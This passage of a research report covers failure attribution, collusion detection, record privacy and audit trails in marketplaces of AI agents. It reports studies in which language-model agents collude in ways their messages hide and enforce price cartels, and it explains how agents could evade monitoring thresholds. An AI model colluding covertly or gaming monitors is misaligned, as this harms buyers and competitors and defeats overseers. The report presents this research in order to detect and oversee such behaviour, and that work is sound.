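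Wang and colleagues' own method, CHIEF, does much better. It uses a language model to divide the job into subtasks and map which steps used the output of which others. It describes a correct result for each subtask, then works back from the failure to find where the agents failed to produce one. If a step received sound inputs and produced a bad output, CHIEF attributes the failure to that step. If the inputs were already bad, it checks earlier steps. It disregards mistakes that a later step corrected.

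On agent teams assembled by software, CHIEF identified the right agent in 76.80% of cases and the right step in 52.00%. On teams designed by people, it identified the right agent in 77.59% of cases and the right step in 29.31%. For the financial report, CHIEF should identify C if C received the right filing and returned the wrong number, or B if the filing was out of date. At this level of accuracy, its answer would be a useful lead for investigators but weak evidence for making C's owner pay.

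More complete logs make a large difference to what investigators can learn. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. Who&When contains only what each agent produced, while TraceElephant also includes the instructions and messages each agent received, its settings, and the system's design. Chen and colleagues had a software agent search the logs, then removed parts of them.

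| What the logs contained | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs, settings or system design | 54% | 17% |

When the method could also rerun a job from a suspect step, it found the right step in 33% of cases. Chen and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

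In these tests the method was given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy with full logs fell to 59% for identifying the agent at fault and 26% for identifying the step. Someone investigating the report would probably have the correct answer, since the buyer can't complain until the true revenue is known. But they would have full logs only if all four owners had kept their agents' inputs and agreed to share them.

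Human experts don't always agree on which agent or step caused a failure either. TraceElephant's annotators first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts disagreed much more in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Letting experts mark any number of steps leaves more room for disagreement than asking them to choose one.

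Many failures have no single root cause, according to In and colleagues. In their example, one analyst blames an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code. They suggest ranking steps by how many analysts blame each one. That ranking would help a developer decide what to fix first, but it wouldn't settle how four owners should divide a loss.

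Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of fault. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the job, so C is at fault if it misread the filing. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it had an explicit duty to catch the mistake and missed it. If A had instructions to check every figure against the filings, A would be at fault. The same complete log could therefore support either verdict, and a marketplace would need to choose its rule before a dispute arises.

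### Signs of collusion

Collusion may leave no faulty step to find, because every agent can do its own job competently while a few of them work against the rest. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared what agents wrote with what they did. Their agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients, and two of them also had a private channel. A language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. For the actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, and then compared the pair with everyone else:

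coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

A positive result means that the pair came closer than the others to the best they could have done.

After the researchers added the private channel without telling the pair to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but the message score rose by a point or more in only two. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "hidden collusion" for cases where the actions look collusive and the messages don't. The rise in 11 models is weak evidence by itself, because any rise counted and about half the models might show one by chance. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models met the threshold on each measure.

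Some agents instead planned to collude in their messages but then often acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An overseer who read only the messages would accuse these agents and miss the hidden cases. Actions are harder to judge in a real market, however. Colosseum's auditor knows which agents might be colluding and can calculate what each could have earned, but a marketplace overseer would usually know neither.

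Prices and profits can mislead investigators too. A cartel can hold together only if its members expect to suffer for undercutting one another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in a simulated market and then paired each one with a copy of itself. Some had trained against a rival that copied their last price, others against a rival that kept undercutting them. Pairs of both kinds could settle on prices of about twice their costs and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their sales records would look the same.

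To tell them apart, Tran and Yu copied the running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the result with an undisturbed copy. Agents that had trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so undercutting was profitable. Agents that had trained against the undercutting rival could match the cut in full, and when they did, undercutting lost money. Only these agents were enforcing a cartel, and they did so in four of nine training runs.

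Tran and Yu conclude that evidence from market outcomes is "insufficient in either direction". High profits don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel, and agents that would punish a rival may still earn normal profits. In their tests, GPT-5.2 matched price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The agents' written reasoning was no more reliable, since several other models wrote about price wars but never started one.

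These were simple markets with two firms, and most of the trained models were very small. But the same difficulty would arise with larger models, because if no agent ever cuts a price, the log contains no response to a cut. An investigator would have to test the response in a replica of the market, which would require records of each agent's model version, settings and instructions as well as its prices.

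## Who should be allowed to read the records?

The records that explain the wrong revenue figure would also help competitors. The buyer's order shows which company it may invest in, and anyone who reads it early enough could buy the shares first. A's entries list its suppliers and what it paid them, so a customer could skip A and hire C directly. C's reasoning traces reveal how it reads a filing, which is the skill it sells. Any record can also contain personal data, such as the name and email address of the analyst who placed the buyer's order.

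### What a payment request gives away

Some of this information leaks before anyone opens a log. An x402 payment puts little information on the blockchain, but the request behind it includes the web address of the resource, a description and a reason. The agent sends these in plain text to the seller's server and to the facilitator that submits the payment. If A writes "revenue check before takeover bid" as its reason, both can read it. Stantchev (2026) points out in *Hardening x402* that the agent's operator typically has no data-processing agreement with either.

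Stantchev built a filter that replaces personal data in these fields with placeholders before the request leaves the agent. To test it, he generated 2,000 artificial requests containing 875 items of personal data. The recommended version combines fixed patterns with a language-processing model. It found 83.4% of the items, and 97.2% of what it flagged was personal data. It added less than 6 milliseconds to 99% of requests.

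The filter caught every email address, bank account number, card number and US social security number, but only 55.1% of people's names. Names often appear in web addresses in forms such as "john-smith", without the capitals and surrounding sentence that the model relies on. Stantchev suggests splitting these addresses at the hyphens first. Real traffic may contain a different mix of data, so these percentages may not carry over. The filter also doesn't protect commercial secrets, such as the name of a takeover target, because they aren't personal data.

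### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting a record's contents does not hide the labels that people need to find it. The header of a Sello receipt, for example, shows which service signed it and the hash of the agent's token, so anyone can see which receipts belong together.

C can learn more because A must show it the token. Figuera warns that anyone who holds a token can hash it and find every receipt issued under it. If A used the same token for all its suppliers, C could learn that A also hired B and D, and how often, without decrypting anything.

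Figuera suggests fixing this with private information retrieval, which lets someone search a database without revealing the search to its operator. That would hide the owner's searches, but C could still make its own. A separate token for each supplier would work better, although the owner would have more tokens to track.

Figuera proposes, but has not built, an extension that would let a service encrypt each receipt to a regulator as well as to the owner. The regulator could then read the receipt during an audit without the owner's cooperation. This would help if A's owner had something to hide, but it would also let one office read every receipt in its jurisdiction.

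### Matching access to the question

Chan and colleagues propose limiting access in two ways. The first is the amount of detail: a reader may get aggregated statistics, individual records without identities, or records that identify people. The second is the number of records: a reader may get all of them, those that match an approved search, or specific ones requested for a compelling reason. Each reader should get the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose. Applied to the marketplace where A hired its suppliers, the scheme might look like this:

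| Reader and purpose | Detail | Records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher measuring total trade | Aggregated | All |
| An overseer looking for circular trades | Identities replaced by codes | Those matching an approved search |
| An investigator tracing the revenue figure | Identifiable | One job, on request |

For the last case, Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve the request. The buyer would show the adjudicator the wrong figure and the loss, and the investigator would then receive the four owners' records of that job but nothing about C's other customers. The buyer wouldn't need to see those records, because the investigator could report that C had misread a table without revealing what A paid for the work.

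Removing identities from the records gives only limited protection. If only one agent on the market reads Danish filings, readers can recognise its records without a name. An overseer looking for collusion also needs to know which agents share an owner, so each owner must keep the same code across all its agents, and a long history under one code is easier to recognise. Statistics can also reveal information about individuals, which is why Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to totals so that nobody can work out an individual's contribution.

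Some oversight requires names from the start. Chan and colleagues cite the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

### Proving something about hidden messages

A zero-knowledge proof offers a way to check a record without reading it. The person checking learns that a statement about the data is true, but doesn't see the data. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, applied this to messages that agents exchange over the Model Context Protocol. After a conversation, an agent publishes a hash of each message and a count for each of eight message types. It then proves that it knows a set of messages m1, m2, ... mn for which all of the following hold:

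- h(i) = H(m(i)) for every message, so the messages match the published hashes
- every message belongs to exactly one of the eight types
- count(j) = the number of messages of type j, for every type

If C bills A for four calls, an auditor could use such a proof to check that the conversation contained four requests, without learning which company they were about.

In a small test with eight messages per conversation, the audit added less than 4.14% overhead to communication, and the agents created their proofs afterwards so that nobody had to wait. But each message could be at most 64 bytes long, which is far too short for a page of a filing. In a separate test with up to 512 messages, the time to create a proof grew faster than the number of messages. Jing and Qi also want agents to prove how much computation they used and that their output is authentic, but the proof program they describe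 checks only the format, types and hashes of messages.

The proof doesn't show that the conversation took place. A could invent eight messages, hash them and prove true statements about them, unless C had signed the same hashes. The hashes may also reveal short messages. Someone who knows the wording of C's reply could hash it with every plausible revenue figure until one matched. Adding a secret random number to each message before hashing would prevent this.

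A bigger problem for investigators is that someone has to choose in advance which statement to prove. The buyer's dispute may depend on whether A asked for annual or quarterly revenue, and a count of message types wouldn't show which. Someone could write a new proof, but it would need the original messages, which the agent in Jing and Qi's protocol clears when the session ends. Zero-knowledge audits therefore suit routine checks such as billing, but investigating an unexpected failure still requires someone to have kept the messages.

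Other proofs cover the model's computation. C could use one to show, without revealing the model's weights, that it ran the model it advertised. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system takes just under 15 minutes to prove a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and another needs 150 seconds for each token (roughly a word) that an 8-billion-parameter model produces. Both are too slow for a $3 job. Even a valid proof would show only that C's model produced the figure, not that the figure was correct.

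### The case against publishing prices

Marketplaces could avoid many disputes over access by publishing all their records. Buyers could then compare what others had paid, and anyone could look for collusion, but sellers could also see each other's prices.

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped to strengthen competition by giving buyers better information, according to *Prissignalering og prisgennemsigtighed* (2019), a report by its successor, Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen. Within a year, average prices of the reported grades had risen by 15–20%.

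In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found little evidence that an upturn in business or a shortage of capacity explained the price rise. They concluded that publication had probably softened competition between the firms. A firm has less to gain from offering a discount when it is published, because rivals can see it and match it sooner.

This is one episode in one industry, and concrete from different sellers is unusually easy to compare. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes a literature with mixed conclusions, since open information helps buyers choose well and firms plan, but can also support collusion. The risk of collusion seems greatest where a few agents sell the same standard service. Software can read a rival's new price and respond within seconds, while the Danish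 firms had to wait for the authority to publish prices.

Secrecy also makes collusion harder to detect. If C and its two main rivals all raise their price from $3 to $5, a buyer who sees only its own invoices can't tell whether the sellers' costs have risen or the sellers are colluding. A marketplace could show overseers every price immediately and publish only averages, after a delay. That compromise is harder on a public blockchain because sellers can watch payments arrive in one another's wallets, though they may not know what each payment was for.

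### Hidden triggers and captured archives

Tomašev and colleagues want to withhold information about the monitoring system from every agent in the market. If agents knew that a circuit breaker trips at 1,000 transactions a minute, they could avoid tripping it by staying at 999. The researchers therefore recommend hidden triggers that change over time, which they compare to financial audits.

An overseer can hide the triggers without hiding the records. C's owner could be allowed to see all of C's entries without learning which pattern led an overseer to freeze C's account. But then the owner can't easily challenge the freeze, so somebody outside the monitoring team would have to check that the hidden rule was reasonable. Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent bodies with the power to investigate.

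They also warn that powerful people or a group of agents could capture a central enforcement system and switch off its safeguards or turn them against others. The danger begins with reading the records, because whoever controlled a complete archive could see every buyer's plans and every seller's prices. They could also use the hidden triggers to suspend a competitor.

Chan and colleagues have a similar worry about cloud companies. A few firms run most of the computers that agents would use, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Requiring agents to come from certified operators could make this worse, because people would have to accept whatever logging those operators chose. Chan and colleagues suggest decentralised custody, or data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data.

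In the case of the financial report, each of the four owners could keep its own log and give outsiders only hashes of it. An attacker would then have to break into four systems to read the whole job, but an investigator would also have to obtain four sets of records, and the owner with the most to hide could delete its log or refuse to hand it over. Decentralised custody would therefore require every seller to agree, before trading, to a fixed retention period and a penalty for failing to produce records.

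### Legal duties to keep and to erase

Article 12 of the EU AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A regulator can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or assessing a person's credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that extracts company revenue would probably not count as high-risk, so the owners of A, B, C and D might have no duty under these articles even then. The Act doesn't require a receipt from the other party to a deal, so an operator's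 own log could be enough, although Figuera presents Sello as a natural way to comply.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, people can have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for instance when the holder no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that the law requires someone to keep and data that a legal claim depends on. The operator of an append-only ledger can't honour a valid request, because removing the analyst's name would break the chain of hashes.

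In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, completed its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The guidelines advise against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles. The law firm Slaughter and May stresses in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the Board does not accept technical difficulty as an excuse for breaking the law.

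The Board also prefers permissioned blockchains, which only approved parties can join. Some respondents to its consultation complained that the guidelines "ban public blockchains". The Board kept its recommendation, arguing that a permissioned system makes it easier to decide who is responsible for what (EDPB, 2026). The recommendation weakens the argument for settling disputes between strangers on a public blockchain, at least when the records concern people.

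A marketplace can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the text of each entry in an ordinary database and storing only a hash on the ledger, computed from the text and a secret random number. To erase an entry, the operator deletes both the text and the number, after which the remaining hash no longer helps anyone guess the contents. The chain stays intact, but anyone who investigates later will learn only that an entry once existed.

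### A market-wide record in practice

The US stock market already has the kind of central record agent marketplaces might need. The Consolidated Audit Trail collects quotes, orders and trades in stocks and options from all exchanges and brokers, so regulators can follow an order across the whole market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required it in a 2012 rule, and the exchanges run it through a company called CAT LLC.

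The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than expected. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* gives a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million and a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) forecast expenses of $156.4 million for 2026. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cost cuts, including shorter data retention. It expected them to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

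Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and an industry group sued over the plan for who should pay for the audit trail, and a federal court struck it down in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The court delayed the effect of its ruling so the SEC could do an economic analysis. By December there was still no approved replacement, and CAT LLC forecast that its $119 million reserve would run out by the end of September 2026. The exchanges have since filed a new fee on brokers for May to December. CAT LLC's revised budget (2026) projects $15.1 million in fees for the year, two-thirds from brokers and the rest from the exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies.

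In January 2026 the SEC allowed the system to stop collecting customers' names, addresses, birth years and social security numbers. Regulators can still link trades, as PolicyRisk notes, but the central database no longer needs to hold customers' identities. Chan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with coded records for routine searches and names only when a case requires them. An agent marketplace could do the same by leaving the list of owners with a separate registry.

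The dispute over who should control the system continues. In August 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the agency would rescind the 2012 rule, change the funding and consider whether it had the resources to take over supervision, as Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*. The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, had already argued for a takeover in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. SIFMA blames the current arrangement for insular decisions and cost overruns, and wants the SEC to pay for the system out of its own budget. A takeover on those terms would relieve brokers of the fees but also put the market's full trading history under the direct control of the agency that investigates them.
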